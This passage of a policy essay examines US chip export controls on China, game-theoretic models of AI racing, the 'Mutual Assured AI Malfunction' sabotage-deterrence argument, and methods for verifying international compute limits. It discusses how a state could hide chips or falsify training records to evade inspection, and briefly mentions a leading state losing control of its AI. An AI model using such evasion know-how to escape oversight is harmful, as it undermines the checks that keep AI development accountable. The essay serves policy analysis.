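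China's purchases of chipmaking equipment changed more sharply than its plans. Sales there fell from about $30 billion in 2021 to $28 billion in 2022, then rose to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. Some of this was stockpiling by Chinese factories that wanted foreign machines before the next rule blocked them, and much of it went into older kinds of chip that the controls never covered. The timing still fits the critics' claim better than it fits a smooth continuation of the 2014 policy.

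Government procurement gives mixed evidence on whether the controls pushed China to replace American technology. In September 2022, Beijing told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, in an order that The Wall Street Journal later revealed. The first broad controls came a month later, so they can't have caused that order. But Beijing went much further with AI chips once American supply had become unreliable. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He was lobbying to sell there and did not count rented or smuggled chips, but Nvidia's share clearly fell.

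It is therefore too strong to say that the controls caused China's self-reliance, but the change in purchases fits ITIF's point that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers new customers. Those customers would help Huawei find faults in its chips and software, which government funding alone could not easily have done.

### A world without controls

Advocates of denial are right only if, without controls, Chinese companies would have bought many more Nvidia chips and built better models with them, reducing the lag to well below seven months. The companies have been willing to rent chips abroad, and some buyers have been willing to pay smugglers, which suggests that they would at least have bought the chips.

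Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have had less money to spend on AI than their American rivals. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. Some of the gap in computing would therefore have existed anyway, and advocates who credit the controls with all of it overstate their effect.

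If the critics are right, China without export controls would have a weaker chip industry and models about as good as its current ones. Nvidia would still supply most of China's AI computing, Huawei would be struggling to find buyers, and Washington could still threaten to cut off supply. The part about Huawei is plausible, but it is harder to believe that several times more computing would have made almost no difference to the models of companies that constantly complain of having too little.

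The controls most likely set China's AI models back by some months and gave its chipmakers a market. How a government weighs these effects depends on when it expects AI to matter most. The delay matters more than the boost to China's chip factories if the decisive years come before 2030, and less if they come later.

### Bad rules and weak enforcement

Chinese developers have obtained a lot of American computing power since 2022. This is proof of several different things, though people often cite it as proof that denying China access doesn't work.

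| Source of computing power | Did the rules allow it? | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips, until late 2023 | Yes | A better threshold in 2022 |
| H20 chips | Yes until April 2025, then with a licence | A lower threshold in 2023 |
| H200 chips | Yes, with a licence | A decision not to sell |
| Rented chips abroad | Disputed | A clear rule, which came in November 2026 |
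| Huawei chips with processors from TSMC | No | Closer checks on TSMC's customers |
| Smuggled chips | No | Inspections and prosecutions |

DeepSeek's V3 is an example of what a badly drawn threshold allowed. BIS fixed the threshold within a year, but a company that had already bought H800s could keep using them. The 900,000 approvals reflect a choice to sell, so more inspection would not have prevented them. Only the cases in the last two rows, and perhaps some of the renting, are enforcement failures in the ordinary sense.

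According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department did not replace the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Reuters reported that a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026. After questioning Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, Meeks said Teter knew of no checks on the H200s after they were delivered to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's account of Teter's testimony, the department showed Nvidia the proposed conditions on those sales before setting them, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed their views to the government.

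Supporters of denial can fairly say that nobody has tried the policy in full, but critics have a fair answer: a policy that needs a determined government, honest resellers and Malaysia's cooperation will usually be carried out only in part. Malaysia may cooperate. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

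A better test begins on 17 February 2027, when foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold will need licences to continue. If BIS grants few licences and Washington does not offset the loss with H200 exports, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year or so. If the lag stays at about seven months, either Chinese developers still have access to the chips or they need them less than both sides have assumed.

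## Whether exclusion drives states to race

Chip controls may have slowed China's AI development and also made Beijing more determined to catch up, so a seven-month lag is poor evidence of how hard China is trying. Whether exclusion makes a state race depends on what it expects to gain by holding back and how far it trusts its rival to hold back too.

### The price of trust

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. The payoffs below are invented to show how a change in one expectation can affect a decision, and are not estimates for the United States or China.

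| | Its rival restrains | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a state that is sure its rival will hold back does best to hold back too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone.

Suppose a state believes its rival will show restraint with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is above 2/3.

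An agreement could instead lock in an excluded state's disadvantage, for example by capping both programmes while the chip controls stay in place. If mutual restraint gives that state 3.2 instead of 4, it will restrain only if 3.2p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above about 0.91. A state that thought its rival 80% likely to keep its word would have accepted the original deal but would refuse this one. Cutting the deal's value by a fifth reduces the doubt the state can tolerate from 33% to 9%.

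Early warning, by contrast, lowers the threshold for p, because a state that quickly learns of its rival's cheating can start racing before it is far behind. If this raises the deceived state's payoff from 0 to 1, the original deal needs a p of only 1/2. Early warning helps less with the deal that freezes the state behind its rival, where the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.83.

If the payoff from racing alone is 5, no level of trust is enough to make a state hold back, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would get only 4 by restraining itself. Warning the victim changes this only if the warning lets the victim respond in a way that lowers the cheater's payoff below 4. People who expect advanced AI to give its first owner lasting dominance are assuming a payoff like this, whether or not they state it.

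Supporters of denial can use the same game to make their case. If China has so few chips that it gains little from a race, its payoff when both sides race might fall from 2 to 1, and the trust it needs for the original deal falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But if the deal also freezes China behind, the threshold is 0.83, above the 2/3 needed without controls. These numbers are invented, and others would give a different balance, but the example suggests that chip controls help an agreement most when Washington offers to ease them as part of it, as Goldstein and Salib propose.

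### What rivals know about each other

More information makes restraint easier in the game above, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which more information makes a disaster more likely.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds another team winning safely. At 0 it doesn't mind, and at 1 it minds as much as it would mind a disaster.

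If the teams can see one another's abilities, the leader's caution is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could win by being slightly less careful, and would rather take that risk than lose. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's caution is only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.4 would let it raise its caution to 0.5.

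Under this formula, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, as Amodei hopes, but more enmity makes it less careful, as his critics fear. If chip controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity, the risk would not change.

More information can make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and abilities that fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a caution of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both abilities are public, the average lead is a third, so the leader's average caution is also a third and the risk rises to 67%. The risk is higher because a team with a rival close behind knows that cutting a corner will change who wins, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell. *Racing to the precipice* calls this effect surprising in its abstract, and adds that more teams and more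 enmity can also increase the danger.

This complicates the case for openness, because critics of isolation usually count any loss of knowledge about China's AI as a harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how far a rival has got makes a team careless. Early warning in the stag hunt means knowing whether a rival has kept a promise, and the teams in the model never make promises. But one inspection can reveal both kinds of information. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns whether its owner is obeying a cap and roughly how close the race is. A check that revealed only whether the owner was complying would avoid some of this problem.

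The teams in the model also have accurate information, which governments seldom have. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on whether speed or ignorance is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps thinks it is ignorance. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. A fast race that rivals could follow, through published tests and the amount of computing each side used, might therefore be safer than a slow and murky one. She accepts that a state may lose by being open if its rival stays secretive, and that China might prefer secrecy.

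Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger, and he cites evidence from companies. By 2025, he writes, outside testers typically had a finished model for between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier developers sometimes held one back for many months. He accepts that better safety procedures explain some of the change, but says developers were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also adopted policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

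The companies' behaviour fits the model quite well, since they follow one another's progress closely. It is much weaker evidence about states, and it has nothing to do with exclusion, because all three could buy the best chips. Kreps may also be right about a different danger, since she worries mainly that a government will misread its rival and start a war, while Armstrong and colleagues worry that a rushed developer will cause an accident. More openness could reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of an accident.

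### Why Washington stopped sorting its customers

The United States may have excluded China in response to a perceived threat. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) asks what made Washington treat Chinese technology as a threat. He uses process tracing, which follows one case through time to see whether the supposed cause came first and led to the effect. He uses the strictness of U.S. export controls on China to measure how threatened Washington felt.

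Distinguishability usually refers to a technology, but Kot argues that it also depends on how easily a country's government can direct its companies and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. Taiwan's chips do not frighten the US government, for example, although they are far better than China's.

Neither mattered much in the 1980s. Washington wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 and the end of the Soviet Union, Washington no longer wanted to help the Chinese army, but American companies still wanted Chinese customers and European governments had little interest in strict controls. Washington therefore treated civilian and military buyers differently. Under a 1996 rule, the most powerful computer a civilian buyer in China could import without a licence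 was more than three times as powerful as the limit for a military buyer. China was making its state companies more independent and giving private ones legal protection, which made this distinction look workable. As late as 2020, 98% of the exports to China that fell under American dual-use controls were shipped without a licence.

Xi Jinping's policies made the sorting harder to defend. Kot describes a 2017 law that obliges organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services, and a 2018 requirement that all companies listed in China set up Communist Party cells. The government has also bought "golden shares", often stakes of 1%, in subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Its stake in ByteDance's main Chinese company let the internet regulator name a director, who can reportedly veto decisions about individual content.

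Kot also cites a study of 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020, in which private technology companies made up 61% of the suppliers that the researchers could identify. Most of these suppliers were small, young and specialised, so the finding is consistent with Triolo's claim that China's leading AI companies have little or no link to the military. But it weakens the case for trusting any company that calls itself civilian. By April 2025 the United States had put 1,065 Chinese entities on its Entity List, nearly as many as the 1,083 from Russia, which was at war in Ukraine.

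Kot concludes that American controls loosened when Chinese companies seemed to be gaining independence and tightened when they seemed to be losing it. He thinks these perceptions were not always accurate, because Western observers exaggerated China's liberalisation in the 1990s and were then surprised when Xi reasserted control. He also notes scholarship that finds the American defence industry more closely entwined with private companies than China's is.

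Any theory that puts distinguishability first has trouble explaining why Washington sold China weapons in the 1980s, when it saw China as useful. Growing hostility could have caused both the stricter controls and the more suspicious view of Chinese companies. Kot does not claim to have found the only cause, and he warns against generalising from a single case. His thesis studies American perceptions, mostly through sources in English, so it explains the American decision to exclude China much better than China's reaction.

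The 1989 arms embargo stopped China from buying Western weapons, and Kot describes how its military came to rely more on foreign commercial technology in fields such as computers and microelectronics. A former Pentagon official recalled a strong feeling in Washington in the mid-1990s that the embargo had made this route more attractive. Military demand thus moved into civilian trade, which later gave Washington a reason to distrust Chinese civilian buyers. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 also played a part, because it convinced Chinese commanders that they needed modern electronics whatever the West would sell them. Still, the episode is a fairly clear example of an excluded state finding another way to get what it wanted.

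### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that falls far behind can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one state came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals would have reason to act even if they trusted the leader's intentions, since the leader might lose control of its AI.

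The methods range from spying and covert sabotage of a model's training, through open cyberattacks on power stations, to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that each state has reason not to bid for dominance because it knows that doing so would provoke such attacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI states, and they want governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on inspections.

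In the stag hunt, the threat of sabotage could restore a deal that trust alone can't. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it succeeds but 1 if a rival sabotages the project. If sabotage works half the time, racing alone is worth 3 on average, and restraint is again the better choice for a state that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will also show restraint. Sabotage must work more than a quarter of the time to make any difference, because below that level racing alone is still worth more than the 4 from mutual restraint.

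Critics doubt that rivals would know when to strike. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project threatens dominance, and a developer might reach it through a better training method that satellites could not detect. A rival may wait too long for proof or attack an ordinary commercial project on suspicion. Fear of sabotage would also give developers a reason to hide or bury their data centres, which would make later projects harder to assess.

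Karl Mueller of RAND asks how a leading state could deter such attacks, and his answers raise more doubts about MAIM. The American AI industry is so large and spread out that crippling it by force would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks", Mueller writes, and a big attack could lead to war with a nuclear power. A small covert attack is safer for the attacker but would probably achieve less. He also points out that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they learned and try to make better use of it.

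James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, questions whether AI could deliver dominance over a nuclear power. To disarm one, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost at once, in an operation it could never test. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into a city. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic about a rival getting AGI first. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed him, they would see less value in racing alone and be less afraid of losing.

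Mueller emphasises that leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. He advises a state that is ahead not to oversell the military power of AGI, and observes that AI companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment. Export controls could increase or reduce the resulting fear, depending on what officials say about them. Beijing can more easily live with a rule presented as keeping chips out of weapons than with the same rule presented as a way to win permanently.

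Mueller also considers reassurance, such as sharing technology or being open about its development, as a way to make attack less tempting. However, a rival with better technology can attack more effectively. A state can also protect itself in ways that give a rival little new reason to fear an attack. For instance, backup data centres and better methods of tracing cyberattacks make sabotage less useful.

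### What moved Beijing

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before the first broad chip controls. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. According to Kot, it also linked AI to national security and called for civilian and military developers to share technology with each other.

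The October 2022 rules can't have caused an ambition that Beijing published in 2017. Earlier restrictions might have contributed to it, since Washington had already blocked the sale of some chips for Chinese supercomputers. American successes probably influenced it too. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. That October the White House published its own plan for AI research.

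The 2017 plan weakens the claim that exclusion made China want to lead in AI, but it doesn't show whether exclusion later made China hurry. Comparing China's effort before and after the October 2022 controls is little help, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after them. Chinese companies then put enormous resources into building rivals to ChatGPT, and might well have done so even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Almost any rise in Chinese AI spending after 2022 could therefore be a response to the controls, to ChatGPT or to both.

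A rough comparison with other countries suggests that exclusion is neither necessary for racing nor enough to produce it. Nobody has shut the United States out of anything important in AI, and its companies lead the field. Kot cites an OECD count of more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives in 69 countries, few of which face serious restrictions. Russia and Iran are far more isolated than China, and neither has built a frontier model. Exclusion may increase a state's wish to race while taking away the means, and China is unusual in having the money, engineers and industry to race anyway.

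Whether states are racing also depends on what "race" means. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Kot discusses, reserves the term "arms race" for abnormal growth in military spending by two or more countries, and finds that spending on military AI falls well short of this. He accepts that countries may be racing to adopt AI across their economies. Chinese policy after the controls fits that description better than a race to AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for the spread of AI devices and agents through the economy. Yet DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said that his company's goal is AGI, so a Chinese company may be racing to build it even if the government is not, or has not said that it is.

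At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, which American controls threaten most. He also said that AI brings unprecedented risks. The meeting is good evidence that exclusion changed what China worked on, but much weaker evidence that it changed how fast China worked.

### What public statements can't show

Interviews sometimes reveal motives that official statements leave out. For his book *Trading with the Enemy* (2016), the political scientist Hugo Meijer interviewed American officials who had worked on export controls. One who had handled China policy in the 1980s said that the loosening of controls in that decade "had nothing to do with commercial factors", as Kot quotes him. His account is useful because the public could easily have assumed the motive was commercial. But he was speaking decades later, when the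 answer could no longer embarrass anyone in office. Chinese officials who make AI policy today have far less freedom to be frank. A survey of Chinese AI researchers could show how they see the race, but it would not explain the Politburo's funding decisions.

Public statements are unreliable even in a more open system. In November 2022 Gina Raimondo said that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China" and that its controls were aimed at Chinese military power. Thirteen months later she vowed not to let China catch up. A Chinese analyst could not tell from the two statements whether she had changed her mind, meant only military technology, or adjusted her words to the audience.

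Chinese complaints about containment have the same weakness. Suppose an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to be racing out of fear or out of ambition. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a fearful government would denounce a new chip rule 95% of the time and an ambitious one 90% of the time. After hearing the denunciation, the observer should raise the probability of fear from 50% to about 51%. A statement is useful evidence of motive only if a government with a different motive would probably have said something else.

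The ministries that condemned the November 2026 rule did not threaten to abandon talks on AI safety, but their silence on this also does not prove that the rule had no effect on Beijing's willingness to accept limits. They may have been saving the threat for later, or trade officials may not have consulted safety officials.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements, because a government is less likely to take them for show. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and by Bessent's account they ordered few H200s in 2026. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, and that this might happen within a year or two, it should have wanted every chip Washington would sell. It seems instead to have accepted slower progress now in return for a Chinese chip industry later, which suggests that it expects a long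 contest. Other explanations are possible, including the conditions Washington attached to the sales and the supply of rented chips abroad. The November rule removes much of that rented supply, so China's orders for H200s in 2027 should be more revealing. If they rose suddenly with Beijing's encouragement, that would be better evidence than any official statement that China is trying to reach AGI quickly.

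## Whether AI limits can be verified across separate supply chains

A state needs less trust to accept a limit on AI if it would soon find out that its rival was cheating. How soon depends on what the agreement limits and who makes the chips. Outsiders can count chips, but they can't see what a program is doing. When nearly all the chips come from one company in Taiwan, outsiders can start counting there. China is now building a second supply chain, partly because of American controls, and outsiders can't easily count the chips it produces.

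### What leaves a trace

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that favours halting the most advanced AI development. Its *Summary* (2026) of a longer paper on verification lists three things a government would want to know about its rival: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

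Verifying a cap on chip stocks requires only knowing how many chips a state has, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they draw a great deal of power and give off heat. Verifying a cap on the size of training runs also requires knowing how the chips are used. A big run is hard to hide while it lasts because it ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks, but the chips look the same afterwards. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) write in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computations "do not leave physical traces", whereas an inspector can tell from uranium's level of enrichment whether it suits a reactor or a bomb.

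Checking a rule about safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous skills before release, requires knowledge of the model itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule. The inspector must establish which model, data and code the developer used, and can then run the tests the agreement calls for. They add that an easily checked rule can still miss the danger, since a model that stays under a computing limit may be dangerous.

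Military uses are the hardest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious work. The rating for rules on computing in data centres rose from "no" to "yes", but the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited". A drone carries its own chip and software, and few armed forces would let a rival take their drones apart. The understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent described after Shenzhen, has the same problem.

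The "yes" for data centres is stronger than it looks, because Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder. They assumed that developers will be able to train one model across many small sites with little loss, and that better methods will quickly reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. But their rating also assumes that governments do the five years of work.

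Most of the research therefore deals with chips and data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods for finding unauthorised data centres and training runs. A government can use five of them, including satellites and customs records, without its rival's consent. Three require the rival to admit inspectors, and two require rules on chip design.

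### Satellites and electricity

Satellites are the least intrusive method and the least affected by isolation. A large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, which is visible from above and distinguishes it from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

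The research group Epoch AI used public sources (permits, company documents and satellite images) to locate data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and an intelligence agency could presumably find more.

States can also agree not to obstruct one another's satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around the United States and China, takes its wording for this commitment from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Each country would use its own intelligence to check compliance, and a joint technical body would share everything it learned with both of them.

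A data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare this use with the centre's declared work, much as economists have compared China's power consumption with its reported growth to see whether the growth figures are inflated. Because the estimate is rough, the comparison would catch only large violations.

Separate supply chains make data centres easier to detect but make their computing capacity harder to estimate. Huawei's chips use more power than Nvidia's, so a data centre full of them is larger and hotter than an equally capable one full of Nvidia chips. But an analyst who has never tested the chips will have more trouble using a data centre's power consumption to estimate how many operations it can perform.

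### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting means following each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. In the worst case, governments could stop production. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't practical today because it would have to be so big and complex.

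The record of chips already in use is incomplete. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Smuggling makes this record wrong as well as incomplete. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route. A distributor or shell company legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and sends them to China. The shell company then disappears, and the paperwork still lists the chips as being in Malaysia.

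Chips that China makes for itself may never appear in foreign records. When Nvidia sells a chip abroad, the sale appears in its accounts, the customs declaration and sometimes an export licence. But if SMIC makes a chip in Shanghai for Huawei, and Huawei sells it to a data centre in Guizhou, the chip never crosses a border and no foreign seller reports the sale.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ too widely for a treaty inspector to use as a starting point. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, says without naming a source that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in China in the first half of 2025 alone, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The two claims might be compatible if Huawei was using up processors that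 TSMC had made earlier, or if the larger figures include weaker chips.

Inspectors could estimate the most chips China can make by visiting its factories. Wasil and colleagues note that even a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines limit how many chips it can make. Foreign equipment makers already know some of this, because their engineers service the machines. The Match Act, a bill now before Congress, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If Washington refused permission, China would probably make fewer chips, but fewer foreigners would see inside its factories.

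### What a miscount allows

Suppose two countries agree that neither will carry out a training run of more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 13 times the estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The forbidden run therefore needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 14.5 million chip-days

One country has a million chips, but inspectors have not counted some of them. The table shows how long the uncounted chips would take to complete the run.

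| Share missing from the count | Hidden chips | Days for the run | Days if better methods halve the computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,447 | 723 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 289 | 145 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 145 | 72 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 72 | 36 |

Inspectors have more than nine months to notice something if the error is 5%, but ten weeks if it is 20%. The middle estimate for smuggling in 2024 is 140,000 chips. That would be 14% of the million, and those chips could finish the run in about 103 days.

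The first row also shows why satellites are useful even though they can miss smaller sites. A site could hold about 10,000 chips before satellites would reliably find it, and those chips alone would need four years. To finish sooner, a cheater would have to link several such sites, which would mean more staff, more electricity contracts and more chances for someone to notice.

Nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit a country partly based on its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The days in the table are a kind of breakout time, but they are much less stable. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, an inspection schedule that suits a 5% error this year will be far too slow in two years.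 Koopmanschap and Barten also expect verification to get harder as a dangerous run gets smaller, with inspectors losing the ability to find hidden chips well before they lose the ability to track new chips or watch known ones.

Inspectors would also need to account for how the chips are used. If they find all million chips but can account for only 95% of their working time, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 50,000 hidden chips. If they miss 5% of the chips and also can't account for 5% of the working time of the rest, the country has the equivalent of 97,500 chips to use in secret and could finish in under five months.

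The same calculation provides an argument for export controls. A 5% error in counting a stock of five million chips would leave 250,000 undetected, enough to finish the run in 58 days. Export controls keep China's stock small, which also limits how many chips it could hide, as long as the controls don't make the count less accurate. If they raised the error from 5% to 20%, they would have to cut the stock by three-quarters to keep the number of hidden chips from rising.

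China would need a much more accurate count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese chips. If American companies held ten million chips, a 5% error would hide half a million, which could complete the run in 29 days. American officials, however, mostly discuss verification as a way to catch China cheating.

### Inside the data centre

An inspector in a data centre can compare the chips' serial numbers with the owner's declaration and look for signs of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses numbered seals on nuclear material for a similar purpose. Wasil and colleagues also suggest short-notice inspections, which the treaty banning chemical weapons allows, or permanent on-site inspectors.

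*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor sites continuously. The most demanding form, which isn't yet feasible, would add both destructive laboratory tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception.

Serial numbers are only useful if inspectors have a reliable list to compare them with. Nvidia could supply one for its chips. For Chinese chips, the list would have to come from Huawei, a blacklisted company with little reason to share its records with a body in which the United States has a say. The United States and China also worry that inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

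Inspectors need instruments to find out what the chips are doing, and Baker and colleagues describe three kinds. Security features built into a chip could record its work. A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, could record the data the chips exchange and show whether it matches the work the owner declared. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, could show how much work the whole building did.

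The third kind would work together with spot checks. A developer would hand over the code and data for its training run, along with copies of the model saved at regular points. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on a small group of chips that both countries trusted, and see whether they got the same result. They would then check that the total declared work matched the electricity the building had used. The sample could be fairly small. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, and rerunning a false stretch always exposed it, rerunning 60 stretches would catch the developer about 95% of the time.

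A repeat run doesn't always give the same result. Chips round their numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the answer slightly, so inspectors have to tell a harmless difference from a false report. Separate supply chains make this harder because Huawei's and Nvidia's chips calculate differently, and a trusted group of Nvidia chips would be a poor check on a run that used Huawei's. Inspectors would probably need two sets of equipment and two sets of tests.

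Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such checks, but that a determined cheater could evade the on-chip and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and RAND circulated it before peer review. Nobody has tested a full system in a working data centre against someone really trying to hide something.

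One small commercial precedent is the gaming chips Nvidia sold in 2021, which slowed down when they detected that their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had found ways around the limit by the following year, even though Nvidia controlled both the chip and its software and the miners were hobbyists and companies, not governments.

### People who know

Baker and colleagues' other three layers of verification rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Whistleblowing needs no new technology. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and it paid three of them $83 million after a case against Merrill Lynch. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer the same share of fines to people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

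How well insider reporting works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. This falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 people know but each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it.

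Isolation probably lowers the chance that any one person will report a violation. An engineer in Hangzhou who reports one to an international agency takes a much greater risk if the Chinese government regards that agency as an American tool. A cash reward from a foreign government would make the report look like espionage. Isolation also leaves fewer Chinese engineers with foreign colleagues they could tell in private. I have seen no measurements of these effects, and fear of punishment might keep most people quiet even when relations are better.

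### A tracker made by the other side

The dispute over chip tracking shows what happens when one rival designs a checking device by itself. In the simple technique that Transformer's article explains, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a coded proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there over fibre. Network delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is.

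In May 2025 eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required chipmakers to include such technology before exporting AI chips, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, the weaker chip that Washington had just allowed it to sell to China again. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator referred to the American proposal and claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely.

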